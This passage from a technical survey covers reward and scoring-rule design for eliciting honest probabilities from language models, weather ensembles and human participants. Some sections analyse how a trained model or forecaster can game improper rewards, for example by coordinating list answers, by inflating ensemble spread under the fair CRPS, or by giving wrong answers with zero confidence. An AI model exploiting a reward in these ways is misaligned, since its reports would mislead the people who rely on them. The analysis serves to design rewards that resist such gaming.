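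Dividing by a standard deviation within each group can do more serious damage. Gan and colleagues avoid it because, with two options, it removes the information about how far the stated probability was from the outcome. When a single outcome decides which answer was right, the correct answer always has the larger reward, whatever the model's confidence. After the division, only the order of the two rewards and the sample counts matter. The updates are then the same as with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training favours always naming the more likely option.

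A group of samples can also replace the stated probability. In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) train a typed decision model partly on single outcomes from simulated environments. They take 32 draws per question and average the two-draw quadratic reward over all pairs. Each draw receives its own credit, which is higher if it matches the outcome and lower if it agrees with the other draws. They also subtract a baseline, calculated from the model's probabilities, to reduce noise without changing the average update.

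On 68 recorded questions about the geometry of simple environments, their model had a Brier loss of 0.042, against 0.133 for a commercial decision model. But the two systems differ in much more than their rewards. Their model also computes every option's probability, so its exact quadratic score could be calculated without drawing samples. Pairwise agreement is more useful for a model that reasons before it answers and cannot compute those probabilities.

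### Matching a stated distribution

*Sample What You Say* uses agreement between samples to correct the gap between the distributions language models state and the ones they sample from. When asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%, even though it could usually name the correct distribution in such tasks.

For each prompt, the method draws G answers and rewards answer x_i with

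2(p_{x_i} − f_i)

where p is the distribution stated in the prompt and f_i is the share of the other G − 1 answers that agree with x_i. The paper calls this the witness advantage. An answer earns more if the others produce it too rarely and less if they produce it too often. Since f_i has mean q_{x_i}, the average update follows the steepest reduction of Σ_j (q_j − p_j)². Replacing p_{x_i} with 1[x_i = y] would turn the same formula into a reward for forecasts, with one observed outcome in place of a known target.

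In the paper's worked example, the target is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the six answers are three a's, one b, one c and one invalid response. Half of the answers are a, matching the target, but each a still earns 0.2 because only two of the other five answers are also a. The b earns 0.6 and the c earns 0.4. The invalid response earns 0, but two or more invalid responses would each get a negative reward.

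Subtracting the group average causes a real bias here, unlike with correctness minus confidence. Each answer affects the frequencies used to reward the others, so the average partly offsets the charge for agreement. The paper derives the exact optimum. If no target probability is too small and G is at least 3, it is

q_i = p_i + (p_i − 1/m)/(G − 2)

This is the formula for a diversity bonus with β = (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)), slightly less than one half. At G = 64, β is 0.492, and the total variation distance from the target is at most 0.016. At G = 8, β is 0.429, and a target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leads to (0.528, 0.294, 0.178). At G = 2, the agreement charges cancel, and the model does best by always giving the most likely answer. For larger groups, multiplying f_i by (G − 1)/(G − 2) before subtracting the average would remove the bias.

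### Credit for each sample

The paper compares its reward with two simpler ones. One scores the whole group by the total variation distance between its answer frequencies and the target. If every answer in the group gets the same score, subtracting the average leaves them all at zero, and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore divided 256 answers into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores.

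The other simpler reward keeps only the sign of the witness advantage. An answer gets +1 if it is too rare among the others, −1 if it is too common and 0 if its frequency matches its target exactly. With 64 answers, this fails for outcomes with targets below about 1 in 63. Such an outcome counts as too rare if it is absent from the other 63 answers and too common if it appears at least once, whatever its target. An outcome with a target of 0.001 therefore has a positive average reward until the model produces it about 1.1% of the time.

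Both weaknesses appeared in training. The table gives the median total variation distance from the target when training ended, where lower is better. Zipf distributions have a few common outcomes and many rare ones.

| Reward | Zipf targets | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Witness advantage | 0.10 | 0.132 |
| Sign only | 0.60 | 0.151 |

On the other targets, the model trained with the subgroup reward ended at 0.55, the same as the untrained model. The subgroup reward has a biased optimum and gives each answer very coarse credit, and this comparison cannot show which fault did more harm.

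In the main experiment, the researchers trained the model for about one hour on a single graphics processor, using 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson counts. They then tested it on 100 distributions from five new families. They measured excess distance, which is the total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

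| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training was more accurate than the witness advantage on new parameters within the families used in training, with an excess distance of 0.094 against 0.161, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The witness advantage preserved those abilities but still left a large error on unfamiliar distributions. Even the coin, though much improved, came up heads 4.1% of the time instead of 0.5%.

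Results were better on tasks with at most six options. After training on coloured balls in urns and on national opinion surveys, the model's excess distance fell by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds, and by 61% to 72% on an unseen task about the book preferences of different groups. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

The paper argues that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a target. The untrained model's coin flips, for example, were already far too varied. GAPO, a 2025 method that the paper discusses, rewards answers that are rarer in their group than they would be if the group were spread evenly over the valid options. This is the right aim only when the target is itself an even spread.

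### When variety is the goal

Many requests have no distribution to match. A writer who asks for story ideas wants several good ones, and nobody will later observe which idea was correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make this case for creative work and scientific hypotheses. They also argue that variety helps training, because a model that tries different approaches can discover better ones.

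Their method, DARLING, samples several responses to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to group those with the same meaning. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that fall into different groups. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun and the other two each use a different one, the first two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1. DARLING multiplies this number by a quality score. The researchers chose multiplication because the scores have different scales, and training on their sum could improve one and neglect the other.

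The experiments compared DARLING with GRPO, which rewarded quality alone, by training two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts. Among the benchmarks, AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge general responses, EQ-Bench uses one to judge creative writing, and NoveltyBench counts answers with different meanings.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
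|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Training on quality alone made the smaller model's answers much less varied, and DARLING restored the variety while also improving quality. Two other diversity methods did less well on the smaller model. One gave higher rewards to less likely responses, and the other trained the model to prefer the most varied of the good responses. Both produced more distinct answers than GRPO but had lower AlpacaEval win rates. DARLING had a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO across a range of sampling temperatures, so sampling at a higher temperature did not explain its advantage.

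In one prompt, the user asked for a single website to check first for a leather wallet and told the model not to include its reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon all four times. After DARLING training, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. It also explained each choice at length, despite the user's instruction.

On competition mathematics, DARLING improved on GRPO by 3.51 percentage points with one attempt and 7.62 with 128 attempts for a model with 4 billion parameters. For a model with 14 billion, the gains were 1.90 and 10.16 points. Wrong solutions get no reward, however unusual they are, so the bonus encourages variety only among correct ones. The higher single-attempt accuracy supports the argument that variety helps a model find better solutions during training.

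Multiplying by diversity would have a different effect on forecasts. Suppose that quality means matching an uncertain outcome and diversity means the share of other samples that differ. The average reward per sample is then

Σ_i p_i q_i (1 − q_i)

On a yes/no question this equals q(1 − q), whatever the belief, so a forecaster who maximises the payment gives each answer half the time, and the samples contain no information about its belief. With three or more possible outcomes, the best q always gives every answer less than half of the samples. For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best q is (0.403, 0.339, 0.258).

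The same product distorts less as a training signal, because each update again treats the reward as a fixed number. Before the group average is subtracted, training settles where p_i(1 − q_i) is equal for all sampled outcomes, which is the condition for the best q under pass@2. Training would therefore produce honest samples on yes/no questions, but with the three-outcome belief it would almost eliminate an outcome that occurs one time in five.

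## Lists of answers chosen together

The proper rewards for samples described so far assume independent draws. A forecaster that chooses its answers together can coordinate them, so a reward that is strictly proper for independent draws may be highest for a list that reveals little about the forecaster's belief. Lists chosen together can still be informative, but they require different scoring rules.

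### How coordination defeats a proper reward

In the earlier example of three horses with chances p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), honest independent draws earn 0.46 on average under the two-draw quadratic reward. A forecaster that chooses both answers together can name the first two horses and expect 0.9, because its answers always differ and it avoids the penalty for agreement.

Naming the favourite twice would earn 2p_1 − 1, which is less than the p_1 + p_2 earned by naming the top two horses, unless the favourite is certain to win. The forecaster therefore names the top two whether the favourite's chance is 0.4 or 0.95. How often independent draws agree depends on how concentrated q is, but a forecaster that chooses its answers can avoid agreement whatever it believes.

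Longer lists leave less room for this. Suppose the reward is averaged over all pairs in a list of k answers. If the list already names outcome i n times, naming it once more raises the expected reward in proportion to

p_i − n/(k − 1)

The best list of ten names the three horses six times, three times and once. Its expected score is 0.52, still higher than that of honest draws, but its proportions now match the belief.

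Numerical scores have the same weakness. With two members, the fair CRPS is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them, so any pair that brackets the outcome gets the perfect loss of 0. A forecaster asked for tomorrow's temperature could get this loss every day by answering −100 and 100 degrees. With three members, a forecaster with a standard normal belief could put one at the mean and one far out on each side. The expected loss would be 0.27, compared with 0.56 for honest draws.

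No scoring formula can close this gap. Ferro explains in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that a forecaster can work out the expected score of every possible ensemble and issue the best one instead of a random sample. This is the same impossibility as in the one-draw case, with the whole list as the single draw. A fair score therefore guarantees only that, if the members are random draws, the best distribution to draw them from is the one the forecaster believes.

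### What a chosen list can reveal

Suppose a forecaster gives k different guesses and earns 1 if any of them is right. Its expected reward is the sum of the guesses' probabilities, so it names the k most probable outcomes. The list doesn't show how probable they are. With two guesses, the beliefs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) lead to the same answer. Giving a larger reward when the first guess is right than when the second is right would also reveal the order, but not the probabilities.

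When the answers are instead drawn independently under the same reward, the best sampling probabilities depend on both the belief and k. A human forecaster with several guesses, or several entries in a contest, usually chooses them together as a list.

Lists that allow repeats can reveal more if the score treats their frequencies as a stated distribution. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster then picks the list whose frequencies are closest to its belief. With two answers to give, it names the most likely answer twice if that answer's probability, p_1, exceeds the second most likely answer's, p_2, by more than one half. Otherwise it names each of the two once. The raw-frequency score is improper for independent draws because of sampling noise, but it works here because the forecaster chooses the list instead of drawing it at random.

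The standard CRPS does the same for numbers. Let P(t) be the forecaster's probability that the outcome is at most t, and suppose that i of its M members are at most t. Moving one more member below t changes the expected loss at that threshold by

(2i + 1)/M² − 2P(t)/M

This reduces the expected loss when P(t) is greater than (i + ½)/M. The j-th smallest member should therefore be the (j − ½)/M quantile, the value that the outcome falls at or below with that probability. Ferro credits this result to Bröcker (2012), *Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score*.

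The same calculation for the fair formula gives the quantiles (j − 1)/(M − 1). The table compares the best five members for a forecaster with a standard normal belief.

| Formula | Quantiles | Best members |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52, 1.28 |
| Fair | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | as low as possible, −0.67, 0, 0.67, as high as possible |

The M evenly spaced quantiles describe the belief well, because the share of them below any threshold is within 1/(2M) of the forecaster's probability of an outcome below that threshold. With 50 quantiles the error is at most one percentage point, while 50 independent draws have a standard error of about seven points when the probability is one half.

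The right formula depends on how the forecaster makes the ensemble and how people will use it. According to the *Ensemble forecasts* page of its documentation, the scoringrules package treats the members as a stated distribution by default, because people making decisions usually have only the members to go on. Ferro counters that forecasters rarely intend their members as quantiles or as a complete distribution, and more often intend them as a sample of what could happen.

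### Members that depend on one another

Some ensembles fall between independent draws and a fully chosen list because their members are random but related. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, argue that assuming independence is probably too narrow. They suggest that members need only be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

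Ferro considers ensembles whose members are dependent but each have the same distribution q when considered alone. A score is fair if its expectation is best when q equals the belief p. Whether a fair score exists depends on the form of the dependence. If all the members are always identical, for example, the ensemble amounts to a single draw, and no useful fair score exists.

Weaker dependence can also rule out fair scores. In one of Ferro's examples, two members forecast a yes/no event. Each says "yes" with probability q, and both say "yes" with probability q^c, where c is a fixed number. At c = 2 they are independent, and at c = 1.5 they agree more often. Honesty is optimal at every belief p only if a weighted sum of 1, p, p^(c−1) and p^c is always zero. When c is 2, p and p^(c−1) are the same, so their weights can cancel. For any other c above 1, all the weights must be zero, which leaves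 only scores that ignore the forecast.

But a fair score does exist if every pair of members has the same known correlation ρ, whatever q is. Ferro starts from the squared error of the frequency f and subtracts a larger correction than for independent members:

[1 + ρM/(1 − ρ)] · f(1 − f)/(M − 1)

With ten members and a correlation of 0.2, the correction is 3.5 times the usual one. Using the ordinary fair score instead would leave an extra expected loss of ρq(1 − q), and the best q would be

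q = (p − ρ/2)/(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.3 should make each member say "yes" with probability 0.25. This probability does not depend on the number of members, so a larger ensemble would not remove the distortion.

Forecasters rarely state how their members depend on one another, and Ferro warns that the score is no longer fair if it uses a correlation estimated from the ensemble being scored. He recommends choosing a score based on how people will use the ensemble. If they will treat it as a random sample, a score that is fair for independent members is worth using even when the members are only approximately independent.

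### When a correction links the members

Training can find the same loophole without any forecaster setting out to exploit it. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* shows this for methods that correct a weather model's ensemble after it has run. The simplest method replaces each member x_i with

a + b x̄ + s(x_i − x̄)

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and a, b and s are numbers learned from past forecasts. Every corrected member now depends on all the others through x̄.

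The study first applies this method to artificial forecasts that need no correction, so the right settings are a = 0 and b = s = 1. Each outcome is a predictable signal plus noise, and each member is the same signal plus its own independent noise, all with variance 1. The table shows the results of minimising the expected fair CRPS instead.

| Members | b | s | Spread relative to error of the mean | Expected fair CRPS |
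|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, any number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.564 |

With three members, the score improves by about a fifth while the forecast becomes far too wide. With two members, no value of s is best. The two deviations from the mean are equal and opposite, so increasing s pushes the members apart until the outcome almost always falls between them, and the expected loss approaches zero.

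The standard CRPS does not solve the problem. It keeps the spread consistent with the error of the ensemble mean, but the total variance of the forecasts is only 69% of that of the observations with three members, and 90% with ten.

The study then tested an ensemble transformer, a neural network in which each member's correction can depend on the other members. The researcher trained it with the fair CRPS on ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature that started between 1959 and 2017. In the evaluation period, 2021 to 2023, the network trained on nine members produced a spread about 20% larger than the error. The network trained on three members had a much better score, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both were about ten times as large as in the original forecasts.

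The nine-member network's good scores also did not carry over to larger ensembles. Its nine-member forecasts of departures from normal temperatures seemed significantly better than the original forecasts in weeks two to six. When the researcher applied the same network to 100-member forecasts, the adjusted forecasts seemed worse than the originals.

The remedy was a "trajectory transformer", which corrects each member separately, without exchanging information between members, but can use all the weeks of that member's forecast. Its results were nearly the same whether it trained on three or nine members, and whether it corrected nine or 100. The spread also stayed close to the error. The drawback is that it can't use the rest of the ensemble to correct a member. Most of its benefit came from removing average temperature biases, and after accounting for these, its first-week forecasts were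 slightly worse than the originals.

### One answer with a confidence

A list without probabilities can be repaired by asking for the probabilities. The simplest version asks for one answer and the chance that it is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains language models this way, with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model gives answer a with confidence π, its reward is

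1[a = y] − (π − 1[a = y])²

It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero, since its confidence would then be perfect. Let p_a be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward works out as

p_a² − (π − p_a)²

The second term is zero only when the confidence is honest. The expected score is then p_a², so the model should choose the most probable answer. For the three horses, it names the favourite with a confidence of 0.6 and its expected score is 0.36, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.

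*Beyond Binary Rewards* proves a more general result for rewards that pay λ for a correct answer and subtract a proper loss S(π, correct) or S(π, wrong) for the confidence. The payment for correctness does not depend on π, so the proper loss alone determines the best confidence. With an honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p_a at the rate

λ − S(p_a, correct) + S(p_a, wrong)

(The terms from changing the confidence cancel because the scoring rule is proper. The last line of the published derivation mistakenly omits λ, but the stated condition is right.) A more probable answer is always at least as good if this rate is never negative. For the Brier loss, the rate is λ − 1 + 2p_a, so λ must be at least 1.

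The balance between the two terms therefore matters. At λ = 0.5, an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. The log loss has a similar fault at every λ, because the difference between its penalties for correct and wrong answers has no upper limit. At λ = 1, training on the log loss would favor an answer sure to be wrong unless the model's best answer had about a 65% or higher chance of being right.

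The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone, and reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% compared with 72.9%, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

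The reward elicits only the top answer and its probability. In the horse example, it leaves the remaining 0.4 unallocated. Asking again and collecting any different answers doesn't reliably allocate the remainder correctly. Over repeated attempts, a model's confidences in distinct, incompatible answers summed to close to 1 on HotpotQA, but often to more than 1 on other datasets.

### Several answers with confidences

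Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, has the model reason once and then give K different answers. One version rewards the number of correct answers. The other also asks for a confidence π_i in each answer a_i and subtracts the average Brier loss:

Σ_i 1[a_i is correct] − (1/K) Σ_i (π_i − 1[a_i is correct])²

The model gets no reward if any two of its answers are the same. If its confidences add up to more than 1 on a question with only one correct answer, it also loses a separate reward for following the required format.

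The rule against repeats is needed because, without it, a forecaster with two answers could name the favourite twice and expect 1.2 correct answers, instead of 0.9 for naming the top two horses.

To find the best report, fix the list and let p_i be the probability that answer i is correct. The squared terms are smallest on average when π_i = p_i, and honest confidences in different, incompatible answers never add up to more than 1. With honest confidences, each answer contributes

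p_i − p_i(1 − p_i)/K = p_i(K − 1 + p_i)/K

to the expected reward. This rises with p_i, so the forecaster should list the K most probable answers and state their true probabilities. For the three horses and K = 2, it names the first two, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.3, and expects 0.675. Replacing the second horse with the third would reduce this to 0.535.

The confidences also show the total probability of everything not on the list, here 0.1, but not how that probability is divided. A forecaster that put the whole 0.1 on one horse would submit the same report as one that spread it over ten.

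When a question has several correct answers, p_i is the probability that answer i is among them, and the confidences may add up to more than 1. The same derivation holds, but the best report under this reward does not show whether the answers tend to be correct together. For example, if two possible diagnoses each have a 50% chance, the best report is the same whether they always occur together or never do. Puri and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one listed answer is correct by assuming the answers are independent, which would give 75% in both cases, although the true chance is 50% if the diagnoses always occur together and 100% if they never do.

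### Results of multi-answer training

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks with K = 3. In DDXPlus, the model gives plausible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms, and several can be correct. The HotpotQA questions have one correct answer but often lack necessary information. MBPP consists of short programming exercises that can have several correct solutions.

The table compares three setups, all using models rewarded only for correctness. In the first, a model trained to give one answer made three separate attempts. In the second, the same model was prompted for three answers in one response. The third used a model trained on lists. For the separate attempts, "first answer" means one of the three answers picked at random.

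| Task | Method | Average correct | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | separate attempts | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | prompted for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | trained on lists | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotpotQA | separate attempts | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | prompted for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | trained on lists | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | separate attempts | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
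| | prompted for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | trained on lists | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

(The paper calls the first measure an average number of correct answers, but its formula divides by K. The MBPP values above 1 cannot be shares, so comparisons are safer within a task than between tasks.)

Models trained on lists found more correct answers on every task. On DDXPlus, prompting alone accounts for nearly all the token savings and all of the drop in first-answer accuracy. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first, since a correct answer gets the same reward anywhere in the list. On MBPP, first-answer accuracy rose sharply, but the comparison model was weak. Even the untrained model scored 0.34 when prompted for a list.

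The model trained on lists also gave more varied answers. Ten of its lists of three contained about eight different answers on average, compared with four among 30 answers from separate attempts. For programs, however, the measure counts any difference in structure as a different answer. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three programs counted as different convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths.

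Adding confidences to the reward generally improved calibration. The table gives the calibration error of the first answer, where lower is better.

| Training | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer with confidence (RLCR) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| List, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| List with confidences | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

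Puri and colleagues also measured calibration error for the event that at least one answer in the list is correct. Adding confidences to list training reduced it from 0.13 to 0.02 on DDXPlus and from 0.44 to 0.26 on MBPP, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on HotpotQA.

They trace the poor HotpotQA result to the model's tendency to give confidences that add up to 1. The correct answer was on the list for fewer than 30% of the questions, so honest confidences would usually have left most of the probability for answers not listed. The reward favours such reports, but the model did not learn to produce them in training. The same tendency appears in a DDXPlus example, where several diagnoses can be correct and the total need not be 1, but the model's three confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 still add up to 1.

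### Separate calls and single responses

For a language model, the choice of score depends on how the answers are generated. If a program sends the same prompt in separate calls, with no shared memory and fresh randomness each time, the answers are independent draws from one distribution. The two-draw quadratic reward then gives the model an incentive to sample honestly.

When a model gives several answers in one response, they are closer to a list chosen together than to independent samples, even if the model is told to answer "independently". Training on the two-draw reward with both answers in one response would teach the model to name its two most probable answers. For a single response, the model should therefore either state its confidence in each answer or be scored by a rule that treats the frequencies in the list as its stated distribution.

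Separate calls can also fail to give independent draws from the same distribution. If each prompt includes a number, such as "sample 3 of 10", the model can assign a different answer to each number, which produces a list of answers chosen together. Reusing the same random seed can make every answer identical.

The model can write lists and still give the mechanism independent draws if the mechanism compares answers only between responses. The model writes two lists in separate calls, and the mechanism picks one answer at random from each. However the model coordinated the answers within each list, the two picks are independent draws from its average answer frequencies. The two-draw reward then makes it optimal for those frequencies to match the model's belief. A model that believes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) could write the horses six, three and one times in every list of ten, and its expected reward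 would be exactly 0.46, the same as for honest independent draws.

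## Human forecasters, payments and contests

Under a proper score, honest reporting is best for a forecaster who wants the highest average score and can tell which report achieves it. People may lack that goal or that ability. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* observes that researchers typically assess methods of measuring beliefs by assuming that people respond optimally to incentives. A contest also changes the goal, because winning the prize requires beating the other entrants, and the report most likely to do that may not have the best average score.

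### Risk aversion under a quadratic payment

Suppose a person receives 1 − (1 − q)² pounds if an event happens and 1 − q² pounds if it does not, where q is the reported probability. Someone who cares only about average winnings reports the true belief p. Someone who dislikes risk gets less value from an extra pound when the payment is already high. If u(w) is the value of w pounds, the best report satisfies

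q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × u′(w_yes)/u′(w_no)

where w_yes and w_no are the payments in the two cases and u′ is the slope of u. For reports above one half, w_yes is the larger payment, so the ratio of slopes is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the believed odds. Reports below one half move up for the same reason. If u is the square root, beliefs of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 lead to reports of 0.575, 0.737 and 0.834.

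This calculation assumes that the person considers only the payment. Someone who adds it to savings of £100 and values the total by its square root would report 0.7995 for a belief of 0.8. Risk aversion over total wealth is therefore too weak to explain large shifts when the stakes are small.

*Lossed in translation* (2015) shows that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can explain two problems in earlier experiments: reports lean towards one half, and people with moderate beliefs often report exactly one half. For example, suppose someone can get a certain 75 pence by reporting one half, treats that amount as the starting point, and gives each penny lost twice the weight of a penny gained. A slightly higher report gains about as much if the event happens as it loses if the event does not, so it is worthwhile only for beliefs above two thirds. Every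 belief between one third and two thirds leads to a report of exactly one half, and a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.667.

### Paying in chances of a prize

An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the prize and letting the report determine the chance of winning it. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives a general method. The experimenter calculates a loss for the report, such as its squared error, and draws a random number uniformly between zero and the largest possible loss. The person wins a fixed prize if the loss is below that number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

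With squared error, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. These are the same formulas as before, but they now give probabilities instead of pounds. If the person values the two prizes at u(A) and u(B), the expected value is

u(B) + [u(A) − u(B)] × (overall chance of winning)

The report affects only the chance of winning, so the shape of the utility function u doesn't change which report is best. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p wins with probability 1 − p(1 − p) by reporting p, and reporting q instead lowers this by (q − p)². The method also works for other bounded losses. For a numerical outcome, squared distance elicits the mean and absolute distance elicits the median.

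The person only has to understand probabilities and prefer a higher chance of the larger prize, not maximise expected utility. But a personal stake in the event can still give them a reason to misreport. A homeowner whose house may flood might value the prize more after a flood, and so overstate the chance of one. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule solves this problem unless the experimenter knows the person's utility function completely.

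An earlier version of the work, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010), includes an experiment with 153 students in Japan. The students knew how many of an urn's 100 balls were of each colour and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour, once for a quadratic payment and once for a lottery payment. The root-mean-square error was 10.3 percentage points under the lottery and 13.0 under the quadratic payment. The paper describes the lottery reports as eight points closer to the truth, but eight is the square root of the difference between the mean squared errors. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to one half under the quadratic payment, but not under the lottery.

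Each person in that experiment used both methods. In a near replication, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) gave each person only one method and again found that the lottery produced more accurate reports.

### When people see the incentives

A method can do better than the quadratic payment and still discourage honesty. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by varying what people knew about the lottery payment. Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the experiment would select the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 per cent. In each of ten rounds, they first reported that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. The screen showed the correct answer, so confusion about probability could explain few mistakes.

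The instructions told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, and another got these numbers and a calculator that combined them into one overall chance. A third group read a description of the payment rule without the numbers, and a fourth got no details. Each group had about 60 students. The table shows how often their reports differed from the stated chance.

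| Information about the payment | All questions | Stated chance not 50% | Stated chance not 50%, report moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Winning chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who saw the winning chances made false reports about twice as often as students who saw no details. Only 15% of the group that saw the winning chances reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that saw no details.

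The payment rule may explain why. If participants are told that the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these probabilities to 91% and 51%. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, an average loss of 8 cents, while the chance of winning if the urn is blue rises by 15 percentage points. One participant explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was selected. The calculator, which shows that such reports lower the overall chance of winning, reduced false reports but did not eliminate them.

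Another group started without details but learned its winning chances from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues interpret this as a growing pull towards the centre, but their figures support that direction less well than they support the rise itself. On questions with a stated chance other than 50%, 27.5% of the final reports were too extreme and 8.7% had moved towards the centre.

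Danz and colleagues also ran a version without the forecasting question, in which 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lotteries with the same winning chances as the reports in the main experiment. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red lottery had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one. The incentives themselves therefore account for much of the misreporting.

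The quadratic payment failed a similar test. When people saw the incentives, 39.2% of reports were false, compared with 25.6% when they did not. Risk attitudes did not predict who misreported under either method, unlike in Hossain and Okui's experiment.

Misreporting can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. Adjusted for performance, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than women's when participants did not see the payment details. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

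Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The group that wasn't given details of the payment rule did best partly because its members had little reason to do anything except answer the question. Withholding the details is useful for collecting accurate data, but it relies on people trusting the experimenter, and a forecaster with much more at stake would probably study the rule.

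### Reporting a count

Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions with simpler and stronger incentives. Schlag and Tremewan have studied one such question, in which a person guesses how many times an event will occur in n trials and wins a prize only if the guess is exactly right. The person does best to name the most likely count, whatever their attitude to risk.

If the trials are independent and each has probability p, a count of k is at least as likely as k − 1 when

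(n − k + 1)p ≥ k(1 − p), which means p ≥ k/(n + 1)

Comparing k with k + 1 in the same way gives the upper limit. A guess of k therefore reveals that

k/(n + 1) ≤ p ≤ (k + 1)/(n + 1)

A guess of 3 in 10 implies a belief between 3/11 and 4/11, or about 27% and 36%.

The range is wide, but misreporting lowers the chance of winning more than it does under the quadratic lottery. Someone who believes p = 0.32 has a 26% chance of winning by guessing 3 and a 12% chance by guessing 5. Under the quadratic lottery, reporting 50% instead of 32% lowers the chance by only 3 percentage points. More trials would narrow the range but make an exact guess less likely to be correct. With 100 trials, the best guess would win only about 9% of the time.

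The lost precision is small compared with the errors people make when stating probabilities. If beliefs are spread evenly within a range of width 1/11, the midpoint differs from the belief by 2.3 percentage points on average. In the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the average error, counting correct reports as zero, was about 7 points when participants saw their chances of winning on screen and 3 to 4 points when they were given no details. This comparison favours counts because it assumes that everyone gives the best guess.

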